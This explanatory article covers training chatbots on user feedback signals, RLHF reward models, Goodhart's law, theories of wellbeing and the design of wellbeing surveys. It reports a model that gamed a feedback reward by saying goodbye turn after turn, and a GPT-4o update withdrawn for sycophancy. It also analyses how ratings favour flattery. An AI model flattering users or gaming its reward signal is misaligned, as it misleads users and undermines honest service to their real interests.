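# Maximising user feedback as a measure of satisfaction or wellbeing

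## What user feedback signals are and how they shape a model

A user feedback signal is any recorded user reaction that a company treats as evidence of how well an AI system served that person. Examples include a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, a survey reply, and a return visit the next day. Companies that run large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Meta AI, use these reactions to train new versions of a model and to decide which version to release to the public. Their target is users' satisfaction or, more ambitiously, users' wellbeing. The signal is a proxy, a quantity they can count that stands in for the target. It is disputed whether a model that maximises the proxy still serves the target, and the answer depends a good deal on how companies collect and use the reactions.

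### Kinds of signal

Explicit signals are judgments that a user gives on purpose. The most familiar is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response. A thumbs-down shows that something was wrong with the answer, but not what a better one would look like. A five-star rating at the end of a chat is similar but has finer grades. In a side-by-side choice, the user picks the better of two answers to the same request, which ranks them but doesn't show whether either was good.

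Behavioural signals come from what people do with the product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One signal Meta used was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a response. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, lists returning to the chatbot the next day as another signal a developer could use. Users can also regenerate a response by having the system write it again, which usually suggests that the first attempt disappointed them. Engagement means how often and how much people use a product, measured from their behaviour rather than from what they say about it. It needs interpretation because someone who keeps typing may be enjoying the conversation or may still be trying to get a usable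 answer.

Companies can survey users directly, for example with a short form after a session asking whether the conversation helped. The Net Promoter Score, which Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count among the metrics that companies commonly optimise, is based on how likely customers say they are to recommend the product. Researchers on subjective wellbeing (people's own reports of their feelings or of how satisfied they are with their lives) have long used a much broader measure. They ask people to rate their satisfaction with their life as a whole from 0 to 10, and a single chatbot response could not change that rating much.

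Most users never react to responses. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users add by pressing and holding on a response. The hearts were concentrated in conversations involving emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

Companies have good reasons to want such data even though it is thin. The older practice is to pay annotators to compare responses under written guidelines, but Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgments may not match the priorities of everyday users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds commercial motives: users' reactions cost the company nothing, they track the satisfaction and usage it profits from, and they could help the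 model adapt to each person.

### From a reaction to a released model

Each conversation's log includes any user reactions, attached to the responses that prompted them. The logs are too large to use in full, so engineers select a sample, and their choices partly determine whose reactions count. Nie and colleagues first removed private and unsafe material, then reduced the number of near-duplicates, then adjusted the mix so that no single AI character supplied more than 3% of the conversations and at least 10% of the samples were opening turns.

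The developer then trains a reward model, also known as a preference model, to predict which responses people prefer and express the prediction as a score. The reward model scores the trial responses produced during training because there are too many for people to rate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that score highly on a reward model built from human judgments. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers usually start with a language model that can already follow requests, collect human preferences to fit the reward model, and only then optimise the language model against the scores.

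In the classic version, from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. For every pair, training adjusts the reward model to reduce a quantity called the pairwise preference loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

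In this formula, x is the conversation, y_c the response the person chose, y_r the response they rejected, and r the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the scores into a probability that the person would prefer y_c. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and adjusts them most when the model ranked the pair in the wrong order.

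The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged. This means a score has no natural zero, and a high score may belong to the better of two bad answers. Scores from different conversations are also hard to compare. Nie and colleagues found that long conversations received systematically lower scores, more because of style than difficulty.

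Thumbs and hearts rate single responses rather than pairs, so developers use them to train a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a response will get positive feedback. Han and colleagues assembled a million responses from Meta AI, labelled by whether the user had added a heart, and trained a reward model called P[Love] to predict the label. Because hearts are rare, they over-sampled the responses that had one until these made up 10% of the data.

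The developer can then use the reward model to train the chat model. In reinforcement learning, the chat model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm alters the chat model so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. A simpler method is to have the chat model write several responses to each prompt, say four, and train it on the one the reward model scores highest. Companies usually combine several rewards. Han and colleagues fixed the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. They also penalised the model for drifting too far from its starting point, a standard precaution because the reward is, in Lambert's phrase, "at best a proxy objective".

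The company then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users while others keep the old one. Any difference between the groups larger than chance would explain can be attributed to the new model. Nie and colleagues typically put 10% of traffic in each group for a week and measured breadth, roughly the share of the period in which the average user was active, and depth, the amount of engagement among those who used the product at all. Seven of the eight versions they tested after the public launch raised both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Han and colleagues tested their three versions on at least a million prompts each. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages.

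Finally, people decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence its staff had for this decision: automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, hands-on trials by experienced employees, safety checks, and a small A/B test that covered thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. After release, the new model's conversations supply the logs for the next round. Nie and colleagues repeated this process through 15 versions.

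User reactions can shape a model even when they aren't used as a direct reward. Nie and colleagues took their main reward from paid annotators and used predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversation only to help select training examples, but they still judged every new version by its effect on engagement. Han and colleagues used user reactions at more stages. They trained on P[Love] as a reward and also recommend it as a filter before release, because across ten earlier versions its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users actually gave. That correlation is high, but it only shows how well P[Love] predicts hearts. If hearts are a poor guide to satisfaction, the training, the filter and the A/B test all have the same fault, and none of them can reveal it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) recognised this problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models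 from Human Preferences*, one of the first experiments with RLHF on text. Because the same labelling company supplied both their training judgments and their evaluators, they warned that good results showed that the model fitted those people's ratings, but not that the ratings captured what anyone really cared about.

### Goodhart's law

The general name for this worry is Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote a paper on British experience for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia later published it. He remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when the authorities use it to control something. People now use the term to mean that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once someone uses it as a goal.

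The British case shows how such a link can break. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) recounts how the Bank of England had estimated from past data how the money supply moved with incomes and interest rates. During those years a banking cartel had kept the gap between lending and deposit rates constant, so the data could not show how a change in the gap would affect the money supply. After a reform ended the cartel in 1971, banks competed for deposits and the gap narrowed. At times a firm could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. In one six-month period of 1973, the broad money supply grew at an annual rate of almost 30%, far above the forecast. Goodhart judged that much of the increase was artificial and had little significance for the real economy.

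Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives a more everyday example. Sales of wedding rings may predict births a year or so later, and the correlation is real. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, study predictions that go wrong because people alter the data about themselves once they know how an algorithm will use it. They show that a designer who knows how much money or effort these changes take can allow for them in advance. A chatbot's feedback score can stop tracking satisfaction even if users don't change their behaviour, because training favours whatever raises the score, including features that merely happened to accompany satisfaction in the old data.

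Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart from users. In the version of the model trained with the most weight on hearts, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had given no sign of leaving. Hearts rose by 28%, while the score from a separate helpfulness model fell by 16%. Farewells had been decent evidence of a pleasant conversation, but they stopped being so once the model was trained to produce them.

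### Satisfaction and wellbeing

Satisfaction with a response is a user's judgement of one answer, made at or near the moment of reading. Satisfaction with a product builds up over many uses, and also depends on price, habit and the alternatives. Wellbeing concerns how a person's life is going. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) associate it with functioning well and judging one's own individual and social life positively. They divide it into cognitive, social, emotional and identity-related parts, and include a sense of control over one's life in the last. Anderson and colleagues define it as the extent to which an interaction supports longer-term functioning and life outcomes. By that standard, an athlete can be doing well despite the discomfort of training.

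The evidence that companies use to validate their signals mostly links approval of responses to continued use of the product. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts correlated more strongly with retention. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. They present this as a correlation with long-term satisfaction, but retention shows only that people kept using the product, which they may do even if it does them no good.

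The distinction often makes no practical difference. Anderson and colleagues accept that preference-based training works well where a user can judge success immediately, as with code that runs or an explanation that makes sense. Problems arise with advice on relationships and hard decisions, or with work that a person needs to learn to do unaided. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise, which ratings of single answers would not have shown.

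Critics of user feedback raise sycophancy more than any other failure. A sycophantic system gives agreement, praise or validation that the facts do not justify, because people reward it. A chatbot can be kind without being sycophantic, for example by acknowledging that a user is hurt after a quarrel without endorsing the user's view of who was to blame, but a thumbs-up may well reward kindness and sycophancy alike. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for sycophancy, days after releasing it. The update's training rewards had included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

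A developer who accepts that user feedback can diverge from satisfaction or wellbeing has two options. One is to keep maximising a measured total but look for a better measure, for instance by asking people weeks later whether they regret the advice they took. The other is to improve how users say what they want and revise it, for instance by letting them choose whether an assistant should simply carry out requests or challenge them. Economists first debated this choice in relation to national happiness. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer argued that governments should improve the process by which citizens express their wishes rather than maximise a happiness score.

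## Deciding what the signal should measure

A company that wants a better measure of how well it serves users has to decide what serving them well means. Even letting users state and revise what they want assumes that the company should serve their considered wishes. For example, a woman who hasn't spoken to her brother for four years, since a quarrel over their mother's care, might ask a chatbot to improve the wording of a message to him. Her draft opens with a wish to be in touch again, followed by three paragraphs on what he did wrong. The chatbot could flatter her by calling the draft brave and honest and telling her to send it. It could help by polishing the sentences and leaving the content alone. Or it could challenge her by pointing out that her brother may answer the accusations and ignore the invitation, and by offering a shorter version alongside her own. Which response serves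 her best depends on the account of welfare the company adopts.

### Five candidate targets

The oldest candidate is pleasant feeling. On this view, a response is good to the extent that it leads to enjoyment and spares distress. *Happiness and Politics* (Landes, 2013) groups such views under the Greek word *hedonia*, as against *eudaimonia*, which means flourishing or developing oneself. The best evidence of pleasant feeling is what people report while they feel it. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) describes experience sampling, in which a beeper or handheld computer prompts people at random moments to report what they feel and how strongly. A heart that a user adds straight after reading a response is a crude report of a similar kind.

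Another candidate is life satisfaction, the overall rating people give their lives in wellbeing surveys. Someone with a newborn may be tired and anxious for most of a week and still judge that life is going well. A company would have to ask for the rating well after the conversation.

Others hold that people do well when they get what they want, whether or not it makes them feel anything. Economists usually infer these preferences from choices. For a chatbot, the evidence would be the request itself, a choice between two responses, or a return visit. But people sometimes choose badly. Frey and Stutzer list failures to learn from experience, weak self-control and wrong predictions of how much one will enjoy something. Some therefore replace actual preferences with informed ones, meaning what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Logs don't contain these hypothetical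 preferences, so the closest evidence is a choice the user makes after seeing the consequences, or a later statement that she does or doesn't regret following the advice.

The last candidate doesn't depend on the user's feelings or wishes. It may be a list of objective goods, such as health, knowledge and friendship, or a set of capabilities, the economist Amartya Sen's term for what a person is really able to do and be. The evidence would be facts about her life that ratings reflect only indirectly, such as whether she and her brother are in contact or whether she can now write a difficult letter unaided.

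Welfarism is the view that only individual utility counts in judging a state of affairs. A developer that ranks its models purely by user feedback is applying a simple version of welfarism, so the standard objections to it are relevant here. Welfarists also disagree among themselves about whether utility is pleasure, life satisfaction or fulfilled preferences.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

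*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. In the paper's example, a patient with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility.

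They then divide experienced utility according to when someone reports it. Instant utility is the pleasure or pain of a single moment. Remembered utility is a person's verdict on an episode once it is over. Predicted utility is what she believes beforehand. Total utility is what an observer would calculate from the complete record of moments:

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, which is zero when the moment is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The function v converts u to a scale on which amounts can be added, keeps zero at zero and never falls as u rises. The integral is the area under the resulting curve, so an extra minute of pain always makes the total worse.

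People's memories don't follow this rule. In one experiment, 32 participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one. Of the 21 whose pain clearly eased, 17 chose the longer trial. Their average pain, on a scale from 0 to 14, was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. Kahneman and his co-authors explain this by a peak–end rule, in which people judge an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last. If pain peaked at 8.5, that average is 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one, although the long trial contained more pain.

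The same pattern appeared among patients undergoing a colonoscopy. Their later ratings of the whole procedure had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak–end average but only 0.03 with the procedure's duration. People do care about duration once they attend to it, however. When they compared written profiles of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always chose the short one.

A return visit is evidence of decision utility, but as the toaster example shows, people can keep returning to something that does them no good. A rating at the end of a chat is closer to remembered utility, so a warm last message might affect it more than it should. That is an extrapolation from experiments with short episodes in which people were passive and felt either pleasure or discomfort, but not both.

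The theory has limits even where feeling is the right target. It assumes that the order of moments makes no difference, so a conversation that moves from confusion to relief has the same total as one with the same moments in reverse. It also assumes that each stretch of time contributes independently of what came before or after. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems with both assumptions. *Back to Kahneman*, a later reassessment, argues that it may be hard to find episodes independent enough of the rest of a life to measure separately. Advice about a brother would be hard to measure this way, since its effects mix with everything else that happens between the siblings. Kahneman and colleagues apply the theory only where someone has already judged, on other grounds, that experience is what matters.

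### Contentment that adjusts to circumstances

Sen's objection to welfarism is that people can be content with very little. The argument runs as follows.

1. For a welfarist, a person's situation is as good as the pleasure she takes in it or the extent to which it meets her desires.
2. People who live in lasting deprivation tend to adjust both, because enjoying small mercies and giving up hopeless wishes makes life bearable.
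3. A hungry woman with no schooling can therefore have as high a score as a woman with plenty of food and a good education.
4. Her hunger and lack of schooling are still bad for her.
5. So the score leaves out something that matters.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't complain. She knew things would stay this way and wasted no energy on being upset. A satisfaction survey of the kiln's workers might have found nothing wrong. In a passage that Landes quotes, Sen accepts that happiness is valuable and questions only its "exclusive legitimacy" as a measure of how well people live.

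In *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster makes a related argument about wants. A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If welfare means getting what you want, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. They differ from the wants of a Buddhist who deliberately trains herself to desire less, because the fox changes his mind without realising it. The preface to the book's 2016 edition adds that if wants adapted without limit, satisfying them would give no guidance, since people would come to want whatever they got.

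A chatbot company could face the same problem. A lonely man who has given up on making friends may sincerely give a companion chatbot five stars. His rating would show that the chatbot is better than the evenings he has come to expect, which may be a low standard.

Like wants, feelings adapt. A new pleasure or discomfort tends to fade as people get used to it, which is called hedonic adaptation. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the general mechanism with two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other. A person who keeps a hand in each eventually reports that neither feels hot or cold. Anderson and colleagues apply this to language models, noting that a momentary lift in how users feel may bring no lasting gain. Adaptation can also hide real improvement, because users who have grown used to accurate answers may rate them no higher than they once rated worse ones.

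One reply to Sen and Elster is that adaptation is usually incomplete. Frey and Stutzer report that people's answers about their wellbeing are moderately stable but respond to changes in circumstances. The limitless adaptation described in the preface is therefore an extreme case. Reports of contentment remain evidence, though they are least reliable for people who have had the fewest options.

The more serious reply is that overriding such reports is paternalistic. Jayamma had no false belief about her prospects, and an outsider who discounts her contentment replaces her idea of a good life with their own. *Happiness Kicks Butt* (2021), a post on a personal blog, accuses Sen of being unable to accept that poor people can really be happy. Landes argues more generally that even though few questions matter more to people than the meaning of life, that doesn't mean institutions should promote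 one answer to it. He thinks the same is true of happiness.

Defenders of capabilities can answer that they propose to widen people's options. Offering Jayamma equal pay and promotion forces nothing on her, and if she turns the offer down, her refusal is better evidence of what she wants than her earlier silence was. This seems right for wages and schooling, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, which often helps by giving an opinion. Anderson and colleagues compare a good assistant to a mentor who criticises a protégé's ideas, but also to a parent who refuses a child's demands for sweets. The mentor comparison is much easier to defend, because adults choose their mentors and can ignore them. Anderson and colleagues do want any pushback to come with reasons and to leave the user free to overrule it, and they warn that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance.

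### The experience machine

Sen and Elster question whether contentment is good evidence when people have few options. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), extends the doubt to people with unlimited options. The machine can give a person the experience of any life she likes, such as one in which she writes a great novel or falls in love. Her body lies in a tank, but she believes it is all real. If only experience mattered, nobody would have a reason to refuse, apart from duties to others. Most people think they have other reasons. Nozick concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel. They also want to actually do things and to be a certain kind of person.

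A hedonist can reply that people refuse to plug in because they distrust the machine or are attached to their present lives. To separate these motives from a concern for reality, suppose a person learns she has been in the machine all along and can leave for an unfamiliar real life. Someone who would have refused to plug in may well hesitate to unplug. If so, some of her original reluctance was a preference for the familiar. The hedonist can add that wanting something other than pleasure doesn't prove that getting it makes a person better off.

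These replies defend the theory that wellbeing is pleasure better than they defend a company that relies on pleasant reactions. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her draft is good wants a good draft. Praise only makes her believe she has one, and she would object if she learned that the chatbot praises every draft.

### Whether people choose what they expect to make them happiest

Nozick's case is extreme, and ordinary choices might be different. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, put everyday dilemmas to 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults reached by telephone, and 633 Cornell University students. No group saw all 13 scenarios. One scenario offered a choice between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours' sleep a night and a job that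 paid $140,000 and allowed six. Most respondents said which option they would choose and which would give them higher subjective wellbeing, meaning either happiness or life satisfaction.

The two answers agreed 83% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly in one direction. In the Denver sample, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, while only 1% did the opposite. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, it affected people's choices more than it affected their expected happiness. As a check, the researchers asked students to choose between an apple and an orange, where little but enjoyment was at stake, and only 5% gave conflicting answers.

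Conflict was much more common in the students' important decisions. When they chose between following a passion and taking a more practical career, 35% of those who expected a difference in happiness thought the passion would make them happier but chose the practical career, and only 3% did the reverse.

The students also rated the options on 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice. A one-point increase in expected happiness on a seven-point scale was associated with an increase of 0.46 on the six-point choice scale, compared with 0.12 for sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status. With happiness alone, the model explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other 11 aspects raised this to 41%. For the choice between passion and career, the share explained rose from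 24% to 37%.

These were hypothetical choices, and asking each person both questions may have encouraged different answers. When separate groups answered each question, the average gap shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. People who choose against their expected happiness may simply be making a mistake. Only 7% of the students called any such choice an error, though 23% expected to regret one.

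In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin and the same co-authors (2014) studied a real, high-stakes decision. American medical students rank the hospital training programmes, called residencies, where they would like to work, and a matching system assigns them places. The system gives them good reason to rank honestly. The researchers surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools shortly after the ranking deadline. The students reported their top four programmes and rated each from 1 to 100 for the happiness and life satisfaction they expected there, for where it would put them on a ladder from the worst to the best possible life, and for nine features such as prestige, location and social life.

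Prestige mattered a good deal to the students' choices but hardly affected their expected happiness. Between two programmes that differed only by 20 points of prestige, a student had an estimated 62% chance of choosing the more prestigious one, but only a 50% chance of expecting to be happier there. Social life mattered more to expected happiness than to choice. Including students' predictions of their happiness during the rest of their careers and in retirement didn't remove these differences.

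Even so, students often preferred the programme that they expected to score higher on these measures. Leaving out ties, they preferred the one with higher expected happiness in 71% of pairs, higher expected life satisfaction in 77%, and a higher expected ladder rating in 80%. This is possible because a programme that is better in most respects scores higher on almost any measure. The measures give different results when a student must give up one good thing for another. Something similar probably holds for chatbots. If a new version is clearer, faster and more accurate, it will score better on any reasonable target, but if it is warmer and less frank, the result depends on which target the company has chosen.

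Both studies support Nozick's claim that people want things besides their own happiness. Whether getting those things makes people better off is a question about values, which the studies can't settle. The 2012 survey ended with a small trial that is also relevant to Sen's argument, in which students chose between worlds with and without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained. Some chose the freedoms despite expecting to be happier without them, and significantly fewer did the reverse.

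### Ranking three responses to one draft

The table's entries for the woman writing to her brother are based on the assumptions that she hopes for a reconciliation and that the chatbot's warning about the accusations is correct.

| Target | Best | Middle | Worst | What decides the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feeling while reading | Flatter | Help | Challenge | Praise is enjoyable and criticism stings |
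| Pleasant feeling over the following months | Challenge | Help | Flatter | The brother's reply outweighs a minute's discomfort |
| Life satisfaction | Challenge | Help | Flatter | Only a lasting change between them would affect it, and one message may not bring that about |
| Fulfilled preferences, as stated | Help | Challenge | Flatter | She asked for better wording, and praise changes nothing |
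| Informed preferences | Challenge | Help | Flatter | She would want to know how he is likely to read the draft |
| Capabilities and objective goods | Challenge | Help | Flatter | It gives the relationship its best chance and shows her another way to approach him |

Much of this depends on facts about her and her brother that the chatbot has only if she supplies them. If she has given up on him and only wants to have her say, polishing the draft is best on informed preferences too, and the challenge pushes her towards a reconciliation she doesn't want. If he respects bluntness, the warning is wrong and the shorter version could do harm. Informed preferences seem the most defensible target for a case like this because they allow for correction while leaving the goal to her, but they are also among the hardest to observe.

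A thumbs-up would record that she approved of a response at about the time she read it, before she had sent anything. The log would contain the same entry whether she approved of the flattery because it felt good, the polished draft because she had asked for it, or the challenge because she saw the point. This favours flattery, because its benefit comes at once, while the main benefit of the challenge depends on a reply that may take weeks to arrive and that the company will probably never see.

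## Collecting ratings and survey answers: what they record

The woman's thumbs-up would be recorded only if she noticed the button, formed an opinion of the response and thought it worth a click. Her rating could still be a poor guide to her welfare, even before anyone trains a model on it. It may reflect a good mood, or annoyance at something that happened a minute earlier. The users who click may also differ from the many who don't. Researchers who run happiness surveys have measured several of these effects, usually with better data than chatbot companies have published.

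### Who answers

Thumbs ratings, like Meta's hearts, are rare. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers attribute this to the developers' reluctance to interrupt their work. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give such ratings, and earlier evidence that frequent requests for feedback can make people less satisfied.

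Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not the bias that arises when people with certain opinions are more likely to respond. If raters were typical users, a small sample wouldn't matter much. With 200 ratings split about evenly, the approval rate would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and 10,000 ratings would cut that to one point. But according to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), users tend to rate a response because it delighted them or, far more often, because something broke.

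Suppose that 8,300 of 10,000 conversations satisfied the user. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 9.5% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the company receives 83 thumbs-up and about 160 thumbs-down. Its approval rate is 34%, although 83% of its users were satisfied. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a real system with a raw approval rate of 34% and a corrected estimate of 83%. Correcting the figure is difficult because the company sees only the clicks. It would receive the same clicks from a system that satisfied only 34% of users, if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond.

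Their correction groups conversations by topic, estimates approval within each topic, and weights the topics by their share of all conversations rather than their share of ratings. They tested it on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating users who rated selectively. The plain average of the simulated ratings missed the true figure by 25 to 43 percentage points. The correction alone missed by 22 to 33 points, and by 4 to 13 points when they added rough assumptions about how response rates vary.

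Companies can also look for opinions in users' follow-up messages. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the tone of these messages and found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had ratings. The model agreed with two of the researchers 75% of the time on a sample they labelled by hand. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one, perhaps because a user often has to complain to get a better answer but gains nothing by saying thanks.

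Follow-up messages, however, are hard to interpret. *WildReward* (2026), which describes reward models trained on such messages, counts a relevant follow-up question as a sign of approval because it suggests the user is involved. Yet among the Google developers, conversations with a negative tone were the longest, at about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes this kind of feedback as useful for understanding users but noisy as a learning signal.

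### What users can judge, and when

Users know better than anyone else what they were trying to do and whether a response helped them do it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares answers that a language model revised with and without the user's feedback. Revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem more often, but AI judges frequently preferred those made without it. The paper cautiously suggests that feedback may contain information the judging models lack.

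Users are less reliable judges of whether a response is true. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be satisfied with a plausible answer that contains a subtle error, or frustrated by a correct one that she doesn't understand. *WildReward* reports a similar problem with refusals, where users often reacted negatively even when a model was right to decline a request. It used another language model to look for these unjustified complaints and corrected about 572 labels.

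The best time to ask users about a response depends on what the company wants to know. Asking immediately works better for learning how they experienced reading it, because people forget how they felt. For this reason, the OECD (2025) advises national statistics offices to ask about feelings over the past 24 hours or less. Asking later works better for learning the results of acting on the response, since more of the consequences have appeared by then.

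### Three ways to ask how people are doing

Surveys of subjective wellbeing differ mainly in how much people have to remember and sum up to answer them. A single question about life satisfaction takes seconds to answer, so researchers can put it to thousands of people. In the version used by the polling company Gallup, respondents imagine a ladder with rungs numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Respondents have to decide on the spot which parts of their lives to consider.

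Experience sampling prompts people at random times to report how they feel at that moment, before they forget or reinterpret it. But the repeated interruptions are a burden, and people who put up with them for days may not be typical.

Day reconstruction is a compromise that Daniel Kahneman and a different group of co-authors introduced in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). Respondents go back over the previous day as a series of episodes, such as the journey to work or lunch with a friend, and report what they felt during each. Researchers can then weight the feelings by time:

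average feeling = (h₁f₁ + h₂f₂ + … + hₙfₙ) / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

Here h is the length of an episode in hours and f is the feeling the respondent reports for it. Someone who rates two hours of housework at 2 out of 6, eight hours of work at 3 and four hours with friends at 5 has an average of 48/14, or about 3.4. A researcher could list time spent with a chatbot as an episode and compare its rating with those of the episodes around it.

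The method depends on people remembering yesterday accurately, which they seem to do fairly well. Reports from 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling. *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect* cites a more direct test by Dockray and colleagues, who used both methods with the same 94 working women. After adjustment for measurement error, the correlations between the two sets of reports ranged from 0.58 to 0.90.

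However, questions about feelings give different results from questions about life as a whole. In *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (2012), the economist Angus Deaton analysed about a million Gallup interviews from 2008 to 2010. Feelings were better at weekends than on weekdays, with Fridays in between, while average ladder scores hardly changed over the week. Across countries, ladder scores correlated at 0.83 with the logarithm of national income per person, but the share of people who had felt a lot of happiness the day before was only weakly related to income.

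Deaton's comparison is relevant to Sen's argument about people who grow used to deprivation. Many people in poor countries report being happy from day to day, as Sen would expect, but they generally also say their lives are going badly. Adaptation therefore seems to affect reports of feeling more than judgments of life as a whole. This favours life evaluation, but it doesn't help with a case like Jayamma's, where a person may judge her life by what she has come to expect.

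### Mood, wording and question order

People judge their lives when they are asked to, rather than recalling a settled score, so whatever is on their minds at the time can affect the answer. Deaton suspects that the word "satisfied" invites people to report their current mood, and that the ladder question may do this less. Moods improved at weekends and ladder scores didn't, which gives him some support. A remark typed to a chatbot probably depends more on mood. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's personality or stress level may affect the tone of her messages regardless of what the assistant wrote.

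In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) studied how 1,581 British adults interpreted the Cantril Ladder question by analysing the words they gave in response. The image of a ladder led people to think about power and money. Those are part of a good life, but the question may give them too much weight by bringing them to mind.

Smaller details of a survey also affect the answers. The OECD recommends separate scales for good and bad feelings, because a person can have plenty of both in one day and a single scale from sad to happy would hide this. People report higher wellbeing by telephone than in person, and some studies find lower scores online. Some respondents give the same number to every question, even when a high number is good on one question and bad on the next. A thumbs-up button avoids most of these difficulties because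 it asks no question, but each user must then decide whether a thumbs-up means "correct", "thank you" or "that made me laugh".

Gallup came across striking evidence on question order by accident. In 2008 it was interviewing 1,000 American adults a day. Because it was an election year, Gallup asked about politics first and put the ladder question immediately afterwards. When changes in the political questions seemed to alter the ladder scores, it ran an experiment. From 6 January 2009, it asked a randomly chosen half of respondents the political questions first and asked the other half no political questions.

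The political questions lowered the average ladder score by about 0.6 of a rung. The average fell by about as much during 2008, the year of the financial crash, and losing a job lowers a person's score by only a little more. Deaton calculated that three-quarters of the population would have to become unemployed to lower the national average by as much. He attributes the effect to Americans' dislike of politics, since only a quarter of them approved of Congress in those years.

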